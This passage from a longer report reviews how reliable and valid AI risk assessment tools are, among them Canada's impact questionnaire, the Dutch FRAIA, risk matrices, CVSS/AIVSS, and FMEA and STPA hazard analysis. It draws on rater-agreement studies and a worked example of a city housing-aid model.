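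The Dutch assessment produces no score, so it has no cut-off to game and no false precision. It also has no automatic consequences. A level III result in Canada triggers specific duties whatever the project team thinks of them, while a Dutch team can discuss a system thoroughly and then file the document without acting on it. Researchers can't compare levels between Dutch teams, but they could give two teams the same algorithm and see whether they identify the same rights and reach the same decision.

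### What the trials and reviews tested

The evidence on the Canadian tool is mostly about whether departments complete it. Kaye counted 22 published assessments in 2024, about five years after the requirement began, and nearly half came from the immigration department, IRCC. In *CIMM* (2023), an answer to a parliamentary question, IRCC reported a perfect score on the questions about the directive in the government's latest management review. These figures show that some departments complete the assessments. They don't show whether the answers were correct, and a completion rate can't be calculated without a count of all the systems that needed an assessment.

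The only evidence on the quality of the assessments is testimony. Benoit Deshaies, one of the two officials Kaye interviewed, said that the assessments had improved but were uneven. IT departments had often done the early ones, and he suggested that technical staff without a background in law or human rights might be poorly equipped for them. Both officials thought that assessments were better when lawyers and subject experts took part. If so, the result depends partly on who takes part, which is a reliability problem for a tool that converts answers into legal duties. Ashley Casovan, who worked on the directive, told members of Parliament that people implementing it wanted to know what standard they had to meet, but that nobody had developed one, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca.

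The Secretariat has reviewed the directive four times. For the third review, it consulted more than 30 stakeholder groups between April and November 2022. The fourth began with literature reviews and scans of other jurisdictions and laws, according to the Secretariat's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*. A public survey followed. Both reviews led to new questions, for example about effects on people with disabilities. These methods are sensible ways to find unclear questions and missing topics, which bear on content validity. The review materials don't describe having several teams score the same system or comparing impact levels with later harm.

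The fourth review did address completion. One of its goals was to "increase and verify" compliance, and it proposed that a senior official in each department sign a compliance report and that the Secretariat publish a yearly summary. The draft text also required departments to record complaints, unexpected impacts and cases where staff overrule a system. Such records would help test the weights as well, which would need re-examining if systems at level III drew no more justified complaints per decision than systems at level I.

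The Dutch trials are closer to an experiment, although they had no comparison group. In 2023 Utrecht University and the government's ICT guild guided 15 projects through the FRAIA, though one was still unfinished when the report came out. The projects ranged from simple business rules to machine learning, in fields such as welfare, policing and environmental protection. The standard format was five hours of discussion, usually spread over two or three days, with 3 to 20 people in a session. At the end the facilitators asked participants what they thought.

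Participants who had been sceptical ended with a favourable view, and many valued hearing how colleagues in other roles had made their choices. They also found the process slow and some of the questions irrelevant. Five hours was enough for many projects, but not all. The guild's facilitators felt that there was often only enough time to discuss data quality or performance in the abstract, when a proper answer required someone to examine the algorithm. All the participating organisations saw a need for a quick preliminary scan, because they couldn't carry out the full process for every algorithm that might be risky.

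Most organisations thought some questions were unclear enough that people could interpret them differently, and several couldn't tell when they had answered a question adequately. Both problems could make answers inconsistent, but each project assessed its own algorithm, so the trials could not measure how much two teams would disagree about the same one.

There are also some signs that the process affected decisions. In a few projects, participants' discussions revealed ethical problems that were unrelated to fundamental rights and serious enough to take back to the people responsible. One participant said the process had revealed things the organisation needed to act on. But Straatman and colleagues found that some organisations had not decided beforehand who would receive the completed document or whether it would inform a decision. The report gives no count of algorithms that organisations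 changed or abandoned as a result.

Several features of the trials somewhat weaken the favourable opinions as evidence. The organisations volunteered, and the project struggled to find enough of them. Expert moderators led the discussions, so the results are little evidence of how a municipality would manage alone. Iris Muis helped to write both the FRAIA and the report on the trials, and participants gave their feedback to the people who had just guided them. The trials are good evidence that a motivated team with a skilled moderator can complete the assessment and find it worthwhile, but nobody checked whether the teams identified the right risks.

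In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, designed an impact assessment for a proposed national platform of medical images from the National Health Service. Research teams applying to use the images to develop AI would complete the assessment. They would first list the possible harms, then discuss them in a workshop with patients and members of the public. A committee would consider the result when deciding whether to grant access. The assessment would therefore directly inform a decision, which the Dutch process does not. It would also involve people with no stake in the project's approval.

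The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Realising the potential of algorithmic accountability mechanisms* draws on the Institute's work with the NHS AI Lab to trial algorithmic impact assessments. It argues that they are useful for accountability and discusses what needs attention before they are used more widely. The platform for which the Institute designed its assessment was still only a proposal when the design was published in 2022. The design work could therefore show whether the people involved found the process plausible, but not whether two committees would treat an application alike, whether the predicted harms occurred, or how often an assessment changed an access decision.

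### Assessors who score their own projects

In Canada, the department that wants a system also answers the questionnaire about it, and a lower impact level means less work. A level IV project needs two expert reviewers and the approval of ministers, neither of which the 2023 text requires at level I. This incentive can affect the score even if nobody lies. For example, an assessor could call the effects of a refused benefit "reversible" because a successful appeal restores the payment, or irreversible because the applicant was evicted in the meantime. Someone who wants the project to launch on time is likely to choose the milder answer.

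The Canadian government requires departments to publish their assessments and provide supporting documents on request, so that others can check the results. Systems at impact level II or above also need a peer review. The Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025) tells reviewers to start by comparing the department's answers with the available information and confirming the impact level. If they find discrepancies that call for a new assessment, they should pause the review until the department has dealt with them. Reviewers should have at least five years of relevant experience, or a mix of education and experience that the department accepts, and must declare conflicts of interest.

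Outsiders have learned some things from what departments publish. Kaye reports that Will Tao, an immigration lawyer and critic of the process, was surprised to find an extra document alongside the assessment of a tool that sorts applicants for a youth work programme. It showed that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affected how the tool categorised applicants. Lawyers had asked for such documents before with little success. This transparency gives them something to challenge, but it came about because the department published more than usual, and Kaye doesn't report that any system's impact level changed as a result.

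Peer review could correct a biased score more directly, but the score determines whether a review takes place. A department that underestimates its risks enough to land in level I therefore gets no review. For example, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine-learning model used in recalculating employment insurance claims show a raw score of 30, a mitigation score of 29 and level I, with "None" under peer review. Level I may well be right, but the directive didn't require an outside expert to confirm it.

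Even at higher levels, the department chooses the reviewers and may pay them, although the guide lists payment as a possible conflict of interest. Instead of the full review, it can publish a summary that it writes in consultation with the reviewer. Both the review and the assessment now have to be public before the system goes live. Earlier practice seems to have been looser, since the Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* lists peer review and the timing of publication among the challenges.

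The guide gives no figures on how often reviewers have changed a level, so the size of the bias is unknown. The Secretariat could estimate it fairly easily with a sample of projects, including some at level I. Reviewers would fill in the questionnaire from the project files before seeing the department's answers. Ordinary disagreement would put the reviewers' scores above the department's about as often as below. If the reviewers' scores were usually higher, the average gap would measure how much departments favour their own projects.

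## Ratings of likelihood and severity

Canada's questionnaire scores a whole system at once. Many organisations instead rate how likely each risk is and how bad it would be, then combine the two ratings. *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective* (Murphy and Matthews, 2026) finds that companies rely heavily on this kind of scoring for AI, often using scales from 1 to 5.

Assessors usually combine the ratings in a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. They pick a level on each scale, and the result is either the product of the two numbers or whatever the designer entered in that cell. Coloured bands then turn the results into priorities, for example green up to 6, amber from 8 to 12 and red from 15. If the city rates the risk that its housing-benefit chatbot invents a deadline at 4 for likelihood and 3 for severity, the score is 12, which is amber.

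Both scales are ordinal, so their levels have an order but no fixed distance between them. An event rated 4 for likelihood is more likely than one rated 2, but it could be twice as likely or a hundred times as likely. Multiplying the levels treats them as measured quantities.

### How a matrix can reverse a ranking

The table compares two invented risks.

| | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the loss | 5% | 50% |
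| Size of the loss | $10 million | $100,000 |
| Expected loss (chance × size) | $500,000 | $50,000 |
| Likelihood rating | 2 | 4 |
| Severity rating | 5 | 3 |
| Matrix score | 10 | 12 |

B ranks higher than A, although its expected loss is a tenth of A's. B is ten times as likely as A, and its likelihood rating is twice as high. A's loss is a hundred times B's, but its severity rating is only 1.67 times as high. The tenfold difference in likelihood therefore affects the ranking more than the hundredfold difference in loss.

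Better scales don't necessarily solve this. Suppose each step on both scales represents a tenfold increase. Then a risk rated 1 for likelihood and 5 for severity has the same expected loss as one rated 3 for both, but their products are 5 and 9. Adding the ratings would correctly give 6 for each. Multiplying them undervalues risks that are rare and very severe, and many of the most worrying harms from AI are of that kind.

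*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) mathematically compares matrix ratings with quantitative risk, meaning probability times severity. It finds that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%. Many pairs get the same rating even though one risk is far larger. Others fall in different cells that cover overlapping ranges of expected loss, so the ratings can't be used to tell which risk is larger.

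Matrices do worst when likely risks tend to be mild and unlikely ones severe. For example, a two-by-two matrix might divide probability and severity, both measured from 0 to 1, at 0.5, and rate a risk "low" if it is below 0.5 on both and "medium" if it is above 0.5 on one. If probability and severity always add up to 0.75, a risk with probability 0.65 and severity 0.10 is medium, with an expected loss of 0.065, while a risk with probability 0.40 and severity 0.35 is low, with an expected loss of 0.14. Every medium risk is then smaller than every low one, so ranking the risks at random would be more accurate than following the matrix. The blog Eight to Late (2009) points out that such negative correlations are quite common, because many situations combine frequent small problems with rare large ones. The city's chatbot probably has this mix of problems.

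Cox also examined a modest requirement called weak consistency, under which every risk in a matrix's top (red) band must be larger than every risk in its bottom (green) band. A matrix that meets this requirement can't colour the cell for the rarest and most severe risks red, because that cell includes risks with a probability close to zero, whose expected loss is smaller than that of many risks in the green cells. An organisation can still colour the cell red to make any possible catastrophe a top priority, but its colours then no longer represent expected loss.

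*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) criticises risk matrices but lists their simplicity, their traffic-light colours and their appeal when there is little or no data as reasons for their popularity. People who run risk workshops also defend matrices as a way to start a discussion and reach a quick result. For example, if one official rates a risk 2 and another rates it 5, they may discover that they have different users in mind. Cox himself concluded that organisations should use matrices with caution, according to Lööw, Johansson and colleagues (2018) in *Management of the Mining Work Environment*.

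This defence is reasonable as long as the score is used only in the workshop. If managers use it to divide a budget or approve a release, a reversed ranking can do damage. The discussion may not need a score either, since participants in the Dutch trials valued discussions that produced no score. In 2008, Cox found little research that had rigorously tested whether teams make better decisions with a matrix than with a plain list of risks.

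### Security scores use finer inputs

Security analysts use a more detailed version of the same idea. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), maintained by an international forum of security response teams called FIRST, scores software flaws from 0 to 10. In version 3.1 the analyst answers eight questions, each with two to four options, and a formula turns the answers into a score. Four questions concern how easy an attack is, for example whether the attacker can work over a network or needs a user to click on something. Three concern the damage to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data or services. The last, scope, covers whether the damage spreads beyond the flawed component. The score falls into one of five bands from "none" to "critical". *The Generation of Security Scoring Systems Leveraging Human Expert Opinion* (2021) counts 2,496 different descriptions under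 CVSS, compared with the 25 cells of a five-by-five matrix.

A single answer can still change the severity band. A flaw scores 9.8, which is critical, if anyone can exploit it over a network without privileges or a user's help, and doing so completely compromises the affected component. If a user has to take part, the score drops to 8.8, which is high.

FIRST says that CVSS measures severity and should not be used to measure risk. Critics cited in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz et al., 2023) say that companies often use it that way anyway. They also argue that the formula has no empirical or theoretical justification and that it ignores consequences for human life, for example when the flaw is in a medical device.

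The AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) extends CVSS to AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to take actions through software tools. It comes from OWASP, a software security non-profit. An analyst starts with a CVSS 4.0 score and then rates ten factors that could make a flaw worse in an agent, such as how independently it acts. The calculation also accounts for the threat and existing safeguards. OWASP's document includes a caveat about ordinal and interval scales, the difficulty that reversed the ranking of risks A and B.

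Murphy and Matthews propose something similar for organisations that use AI. Instead of estimating the likelihood of a biased result directly, an assessor would check 64 observable factors, such as whether anyone has tested for bias and how many people the system affects. As a rule of thumb, each relevant factor adds one level to a rating that starts at 1. A risk of exposing sensitive data with three relevant impact factors (many users, very sensitive data and very valuable data) would therefore get an impact rating of 4. The assessor can then calculate:

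risk score = likelihood × impact × (1 − control effectiveness / 5)

Factors like these are easier to check than a guess, but the arithmetic has the same weakness as a matrix and adds another. Control effectiveness also runs from 1 to 5, so a rating of 5 reduces even the most severe risk to zero. The rule of thumb gives every factor equal weight and reaches the top of the scale after four factors. Murphy and Matthews say their framework still needs empirical validation.

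CVSS has been tested much more, and the results suggest that more detailed questions don't guarantee agreement. Wunder and colleagues had 196 CVSS users each score four of ten security flaws. Users answered three of CVSS's eight questions inconsistently (the route of attack, the need for a user's help, and scope), even for very common types of flaw. Nine months later, 59 of them scored the same flaws again, and 68% of these users gave different severity ratings, which doesn't mean that 68% of the ratings changed. The researchers had looked for flaws and questions likely to cause disagreement, so the typical flaw may be easier to score.

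The inconsistency had more to do with the questions than with the users' experience or knowledge of the documentation, although 30% of the users had never read it. In an earlier study of a previous version of CVSS, Holm and Afridi found that 38% of participants' evaluations differed in severity from those in the US government's vulnerability database. Wunder and colleagues' participants seem to know about the problem, since 85% consider CVSS inconsistent, but 80% still find it useful.

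Raters still disagree somewhat about severity even when the answers to the questions are settled. For the 2021 paper on security scoring systems, three computer-security researchers independently compared the severity of CVSS descriptions. On average, about 15% of the relationships in one researcher's ordering conflicted with another's. None of the three was an experienced vulnerability analyst, so specialists might agree more.

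### How far raters of AI risks agree

The lowest agreement comes from a study of hypothetical harms. *FARSIGHT* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) tested a tool that suggests possible harms to people who build applications by prompting a language model. The 42 participants, all recruited at Google, came up with 895 distinct harms that applications such as an email summariser and a maths tutor might cause. Seven raters with experience in responsible AI, four of whom co-wrote the paper, judged the harms without knowing which tool a participant had used. Three raters assessed each harm, stating on a four-point scale how far they agreed that it was likely and that it would be severe.

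The average kappa was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, which is barely better than chance. (A figure caption in the paper gives 0.11 and 0.10.) The scores are low even though these kappas are weighted to give partial credit for near misses. With the quadratic weights used here, two raters one level apart on a four-point scale get 8/9 of the credit for an exact match. For severity, kappa for individual pairs of raters ranged from −0.23 to 0.31, so some pairs agreed less than expected by chance.

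One harm was that a wrong summary of an article might damage a journalist's reputation. The three raters gave it 1, 4 and 3 for likelihood, and 1, 3 and 4 for severity. Wang and colleagues suggest that a rater who gave high scores may have known something about how journalists use language models. They argue that such differences come from people's backgrounds and that using more or better raters would not remove them.

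That may be part of the explanation, but the task was also vague. The raters knew the application's prompt and purpose, but "likely" has no clear meaning without a time period and a number of users. The examples in the paper's appendix also suggest that raters didn't always separate the two scales. Several harms from the maths tutor got the same three scores for likelihood as for severity, such as 2, 1 and 3 for both. Some raters may have recorded a general impression of how much a harm mattered.

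Participants who used Farsight found more harms than those who used an existing guide, and the harms' average likelihood and severity ratings didn't differ significantly between the two groups. But the raters agreed so poorly that the study could easily have missed a real difference.

*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) reports much better agreement between two assessors, but they were rating security controls rather than likelihood or severity. An assessor scores each control in an AI project from 0 to 3, and fixed rules then determine how feasible various attacks would be. The framework lists which files count as evidence for each control. If the evidence is missing, the control scores 0, which is the cautious choice and the opposite of how Canada's questionnaire treats unknown risks.

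The assessors independently scored 15 controls in each of two open-source projects. They agreed exactly on 18 of the 30 scores (60%) and were within one level on 29. Kappa was 0.41 without weights, 0.58 with linear weights, which give 2/3 credit for a one-level miss, and 0.73 with quadratic weights. The same scores can look mediocre or good depending on the weighting, so a kappa for an ordinal scale means little unless the researchers report which weights they used. Most of the disagreement arose when a project's documentation described a practice but no file showed that the project enforced it. In the largest disagreement, one assessor scored a project's vulnerability scanning 0 and the other scored it 2.

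*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) reports the best result, from a test of AIVSS. One rater first scored a set of threats to a payment system for AI agents. Eight other people from universities and industry then applied the same rubric. After practising on two examples, each rated 15 threats, five that everyone rated and ten that half of the group rated. For each threat, they answered 11 CVSS questions and rated the ten agent factors, and the researchers calculated a score and severity band from these answers. The band matched the original rater's in 111 of 120 cases (92.5%), and pairs of raters matched each other 92.3% of the time.

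These raters had a much more specific task than those in the Farsight study. The questionnaire told them which system design to assume for each threat, so they were less likely to imagine different situations. The questions were also narrow, and people who disagree about whether a harm is "severe" may still agree on whether an attacker needs a password. A calculated band can also hide disagreement, because two raters can answer several questions differently and still get the same band. The published agreement figures are for the bands, not the individual answers, while the inconsistency that Wunder and colleagues found was partly in the answers. So the two studies of CVSS-style scoring don't necessarily conflict.

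Some more direct evidence suggests that raters agree more when they work from the same evidence. *AgentStripes* (2026) describes a scheme in which panels of AI models rate the maturity of AI agents from a dossier of evidence. When both the dossier and the panel changed, 25.1% of the ratings differed, compared with 13.2% when only the panel changed. If AI risk ratings behave in the same way, much of the disagreement between two assessors could come from differences in what they read. However, the raters were AI models, they rated maturity rather than risk, and the two comparisons covered different numbers of assessment pairs (22 and 8).

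Fixed evidence and narrow questions can make a tool more reliable, but they can also exclude the questions that people disagree about, which may be the ones that matter most for the decision. Huang and colleagues' full framework has 62 controls, but they tested only the 15 that an assessor can observe in a public code repository. They also assigned the same impact level to every attack, so their assessors never had to agree on severity.

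### High agreement with a low kappa

High raw agreement can also mean that the raters had little to disagree about. In *Toward AI epidemiology*, Tempest-Walters (2026) used a language model to judge 57 treatment plans that two AI models and a board of specialists had written for fictional rheumatology patients. Using identical settings each time, the judging model twice rated each plan's risk level, meaning how serious the harm would be if the plan was wrong, as low, medium or high. The two ratings matched in 88% of cases, but kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was only 0.16.

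Kappa is low despite 88% agreement because 52 of the 57 plans were in the high category, which raises the agreement expected by chance. If two raters each chose "high" at random 92% of the time and "low" otherwise, they would match in about 85% of cases (0.92 × 0.92 + 0.08 × 0.08). The observed agreement is only about 3 points higher, out of a possible 15, which gives a kappa of about 0.18.

The same model also scored how well each plan followed medical guidelines. Those scores matched slightly less often, in 84% of cases, but their kappa was higher, at 0.79, because they were spread more evenly over the three levels. The percentages alone would make the risk level seem the more reliable of the two.

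Tempest-Walters attributes the low kappa to the lack of variety in the cases and expects the risk level to be more informative in fields with a wider range of stakes. That is possible, since these cases offered few chances to distinguish one level from another. But 88% agreement means that seven ratings changed between the two runs, more than the five plans outside the high category, so the study gives no reason to trust the model to pick out a less serious case.

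Workplace ratings may often be skewed in this way. Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) cites an analysis by Douglas Hubbard, a writer on risk measurement, in which 75% of the answers on five-point scales were 3 or 4. If most of a company's risks get one of two ratings, its assessors will agree fairly often whether or not they have examined the systems. Written definitions may not prevent differences in interpretation. The same article cites research in which people understood verbal descriptions very differently even when they had specific guidelines.

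Some researchers therefore use statistics that are less sensitive to skewed categories. Aviv and colleagues used AC2, which was 0.984 for their severity bands and suggests almost perfect agreement. They also calculated Krippendorff's alpha, which was 0.802. That is good agreement, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.520 to 0.978, so the true agreement could be much weaker. No statistic can make up for a sample with too few cases at some levels. Researchers can reduce this problem by testing a rating scale on systems that cover its full range and publishing how often the raters used each level.

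## Risk lists and hazard analysis

A rating scale can rank only the risks that someone has already written down. Assessors usually identify risks either by working through a ready-made list of AI risks or by following a procedure from safety engineering that examines one system. To compare the two methods, suppose the city also uses a model that ranks applicants for housing aid by need. Each month, caseworkers start at the top of the ranking and offer help until the money runs out.

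### Ready-made lists

The twelve risk categories in NIST's generative AI profile include data privacy, harmful bias, information security, intellectual property and problems in how people work with a system. NIST wrote the list with input from a public working group and revised it after public comment. It included only risks for which there was already some evidence and deliberately left out speculative risks from more advanced future systems.

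*Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) extracted 203 suggested measures from the profile, the most from any of the 13 documents it covered. But the profile's categories are meant for generative AI. Bias, privacy and overreliance are relevant to the housing model, but confident false statements are not, because the model produces a ranking and no text.

In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) compiled a much larger list from existing ones. They searched an academic database and seven preprint servers, followed up citations and asked experts for suggestions. The initial search and consultation produced 17,288 records. They screened 7,945 of these, using software that predicts relevance to help decide when to stop. They kept 43 documents and later added 31 that experts recommended. By March 2026, the database held 1,725 risks from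 these 74 documents, sorted into seven domains and 24 subdomains, such as "unequal performance across groups". A second scheme classifies risks by whether a human or an AI system causes them, whether they are intentional, and whether they arise before or after deployment.

On average, the documents covered 8 of the 24 subdomains, and the broadest covered 20. An assessor who uses a single published list will therefore probably miss whole categories of risk. For example, only 7% of the documents included risks from several AI systems interacting.

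The repository itself has gaps. Its categories come from the 74 documents, so comparing a document with those categories can't reveal a risk that all 74 omit. Slattery and colleagues also excluded documents that were not in English or that dealt with a single sector, so a paper solely about automated welfare decisions would not have qualified. The figure of 1,725 overstates the variety of risks because it counts broad categories alongside their subcategories, and different documents often describe the same risk.

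Slattery and colleagues suggest using the 24 subdomains as a checklist in design reviews. They have not tested whether outsiders would put a new risk in the same subdomain, and they did not have two people independently extract and code every risk. The database also has no ratings of likelihood or severity.

The checklist would prompt the city to consider unequal performance in the housing model, but it would not show which applicants the model ranks wrongly or why. A team could also tick all 24 boxes and assume it had finished. Ziosi and colleagues cite an earlier warning that risk taxonomies can look misleadingly complete when no empirical data supports them.

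### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the parts of a system. It is one of the oldest methods of hazard analysis, a field that dates back to at least the early 1960s, when the US Department of Defense used such methods to assess reliability. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, describe five steps:

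1. Divide the system into components.
2. State what each component is supposed to do.
3. List the ways each could fail (its failure modes), with their causes and effects.
4. Score each failure for severity, probability of occurrence and detectability, and multiply the scores to get a risk priority number.
5. Plan measures to prevent the failures or reduce their effects.

Hospitals usually break down a process, such as giving a drug, instead of a machine. The scales often run from 1 to 10, and a high detectability score normally means that a failure is hard to notice. An analysis of the housing model might include these rows, with invented scores:

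| Part | Failure mode | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detectability | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online form | Drops the fifth child in a household | Large families rank too low | 6 | 4 | 7 | 168 |
| Link to income records | Returns last year's income | People who have just lost a job rank too low | 6 | 5 | 8 | 240 |
| Model | Treats a missing rent record as "no arrears" | Tenants of informal landlords rank too low | 8 | 6 | 9 | 432 |
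| Ranked list | Does not update overnight | Caseworkers use yesterday's ranking | 4 | 3 | 2 | 24 |

The rows are specific enough for an engineer to act on, unlike a category such as "unequal performance". The risk priority number is less useful because it multiplies ordinal ratings, as a risk matrix does, and adding a third scale makes the problem worse. A failure scored 10, 2 and 3 gets 60, and so does one scored 3, 4 and 5, although the first might be fatal and the second a nuisance.

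Small disagreements over ratings can also have uneven effects on the total score. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) gives the example of two failures that both score 192, one from 3 × 8 × 8 and the other from 8 × 3 × 8. Adding one point for severity, the first factor, raises the first score to 256 but the second to only 216.

As printed, the detectability scale that Sulaman and colleagues used is reversed. It gives 5 to failures that existing controls will almost certainly catch and 1 to those they will almost certainly miss. Multiplying by that score therefore gives more priority to failures that the controls already catch.

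### System-theoretic process analysis

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the safety engineer Nancy Leveson developed, starts by identifying the outcomes to prevent. It treats an accident as a failure to keep a system under control, which can happen even if every part works.

The analysts begin with losses, meaning outcomes that the people concerned would find unacceptable. A loss need not be an injury. *E-LENS* (2025), which applies the method to AI ethics, includes loss of fairness. For the housing model, one loss is that an eligible family becomes homeless. The analysts then identify hazards, which are states of the system that lead to a loss in the worst conditions. One hazard here is that a family facing eviction stays below the cut-off and nobody looks at its case. The analysts then restate the hazard as a constraint that someone must look at every such case, whatever its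 rank.

Next, they draw the control structure, a diagram showing who or what controls each part of the system and what information comes back. The council sets the budget, managers set targets for caseworkers, and caseworkers use the model's ranking to decide whom to help. Information comes back through appeals, complaints and case records.

The analysts then take each control action in the diagram and ask how it could be unsafe. Sulaman and colleagues list four possibilities, which are applied here to a caseworker's power to move an urgent case up the list:

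| Type of unsafe action | Example |
|---|---|
| Not taken when needed | The caseworker leaves a family facing eviction at the rank the model gave it |
| Taken when it is unsafe | The caseworker moves up a household that already has a home, displacing another |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The caseworker moves the family up after the month's money has run out |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The family's priority lapses while it is still waiting |

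Finally, they look for causes. Perhaps eviction notices go to a different office, or managers treat changes to the ranking as mistakes. Perhaps the city follows up only the households it helped, so nobody learns what happened to the others. They can then write a requirement for each cause, such as that caseworkers must receive eviction notices before making any offers.

None of these causes is a broken part, so an FMEA of the software could easily miss them. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) likewise argues that an AI system can operate exactly as its developers trained it and still lead to a hazard. But STPA could miss the form that drops a fifth child, because the diagram may show the whole form as a single arrow. A careful team could find either problem with either method, but the two methods direct attention to different places.

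STPA normally produces no score, so it avoids the faults of the risk priority number but leaves the team to decide what to fix first. It also takes a lot of work and expertise, according to *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), which proposes using language models to help.

### Whether two teams find the same hazards

Both procedures are supposed to make the search for hazards systematic, so two competent teams should produce similar lists. In the best-known test, in 2009, Shebl and colleagues recruited two teams from hospitals in the same English National Health Service trust. Each team carried out an FMEA on the use of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin.

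The teams found about 50 failures each, but only 17 appeared on both lists. *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?* (Westgard, 2012), a summary for medical laboratories, adds that the teams' risk priority numbers totalled 1,165 and 4,518, and that the teams agreed on none of the top five failures. One team made 26 recommendations and the other made 39, and 9 recommendations appeared on both lists. Some of the difference could be due to local practice, since the study covered two hospitals, but managers would have had very different priorities depending on which team they asked.

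Shebl and colleagues (2012) compared the teams' results with the trust's incident reports from the previous three years. AI risk tools rarely undergo this kind of independent check. Of 22 relevant incidents, 13 were of types that the teams had foreseen. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, the most common type of incident in the reports, which neither team had listed. The teams' scores for severity and probability did not correlate significantly with the ratings in the reports, although there were too few incidents to rule out a relationship. Incident reports are also an imperfect standard, because staff don't report everything.

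In *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (2014), Potts, Anderson and colleagues compared two methods at a London service for patients taking the blood thinner warfarin. Two groups of five, matched by profession, worked on the same day with the same facilitators and diagram of the service. The group using a healthcare version of FMEA found 72 risks in six hours, and the group using a structured "what if" discussion found 61 in two hours. Only about a quarter of the risks on each list had a full match on the other. The FMEA group rated 12 of the risks it wanted to pursue as red, the highest level, and none of those had a full match on the other list.

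Potts and colleagues used the overlap to estimate how many risks there were in total, much as biologists estimate an animal population by catching animals twice and counting how many turn up both times. If partial matches count as half, the lists shared about 23 risks:

estimated total = (61 × 72) / 23 ≈ 190

Together, the groups found about 110 different risks, which would leave around 80 that neither noticed. The calculation assumes that the searches were independent and that all risks were equally easy to find. Obvious risks tend to appear on both lists, so the true total could be higher. Identifying the overlap also required judgement, and the two researchers who compared the lists at first agreed only moderately (kappa of 0.48).

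Earlier investigations had found that the most serious risks arose when patients moved between this service and others, such as their family doctors. Both groups largely missed these risks because the diagram covered only the steps under the service's own control. The FMEA group did raise the problem of patients not understanding their treatment, but set it aside because it didn't fit the procedure. Nine of the ten participants still thought that their workshop had identified the most serious hazards. A city could make the same mistake by drawing its diagram around the housing model alone and leaving out the office that receives eviction notices.

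One remedy is to have several people or teams work separately and then combine their lists. In *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, Dallat and Salmon found that individual analysts using a related method did poorly, but that their pooled results were significantly more valid. Pooling takes more staff time, though, and even a single analysis can take a lot. Westgard quotes an estimate that published healthcare FMEAs took an average of 96 staff hours each.

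Shorter versions of failure mode and effect analysis exist. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* (Färlin-Helin, Narsakka and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at a Finnish children's hospital, where teams examined eight processes in two to four hours each. They identified 59 failure modes and planned 52 corrective actions. But staff had proposed 19 processes, and seven of the 11 left unexamined were dropped for lack of time. The trial is evidence that the method is usable, but it doesn't show whether different teams would reach the same results, because only one team examined each process.

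### Comparisons of STPA with other methods

Studies comparing STPA with older methods have had mixed results. Sulaman and colleagues applied FMEA to a car's collision avoidance system and got results similar overall to those of their earlier STPA of the same system. In *Empirical studies of methods for safety and security co-analysis of autonomous boat* (2018), an analysis based on STPA helped find more hazards than a method based on failure modes, but could take longer. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* concludes that STPA is a better choice than functional hazard analysis, which examines what happens when each function of a system fails.

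A longer list of hazards isn't necessarily a better analysis. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* (Hindmarsh, Dieterich et al., 2025) includes a study that applied both FMEA and STPA to the same type of radiotherapy. FMEA produced 132 failure modes, while STPA produced 83 unsafe control actions and 472 scenarios that could cause them. These totals count different things, and one cause can appear in many scenarios. A fairer comparison would count how many later accidents each list had already covered.

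STPA also showed only weak to moderate reliability and validity when researchers had people apply it on two separate occasions, and it did not differ significantly from two other systems-based methods. The evidence therefore supports using STPA as a second way to examine a system, but not treating its output as complete.

### Trials on AI systems

Rismani and colleagues were among the first to try these methods on machine learning. In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), they discussed FMEA and STPA with practitioners and concluded that both could be adapted to social and ethical risks. They then applied them to the development of text-to-image models in *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), and found social and ethical hazards as well as technical ones. Four of the researchers had used the methods in training or in industry, but none had ten years' experience in safety engineering. They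 worked from interviews and workshops, and the developers did not fully participate. The study shows that the methods can identify relevant hazards for an AI product, but it does not show how many they miss.

More recent work has focused on STPA. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, finds that it can identify causes that a less structured analysis may miss. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes the use of STPA on frontier AI as recent, and derives constraints such as keeping safeguards at least as strong as a model's actual capabilities and autonomy require. Checking this constraint requires measuring those capabilities accurately.

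These trials show that analysts can complete the steps for an AI system and get plausible results, but not that a second team would find the same hazards or that the hazards listed would match later problems.

Radiotherapy offers an example closer to routine use. Hindmarsh and colleagues list two failure mode and effects analyses of the Radiation Planning Assistant, software that automates treatment planning, partly with machine learning. The 2019 analysis identified 68 failure modes and the 2022 analysis identified 290, of which 126 were specific to the software. The later analysis also counted failures in the wider workflow, so the difference doesn't measure disagreement, but it shows how much the number of hazards depends on the scope of the analysis.

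### What experience in aviation and medicine can show

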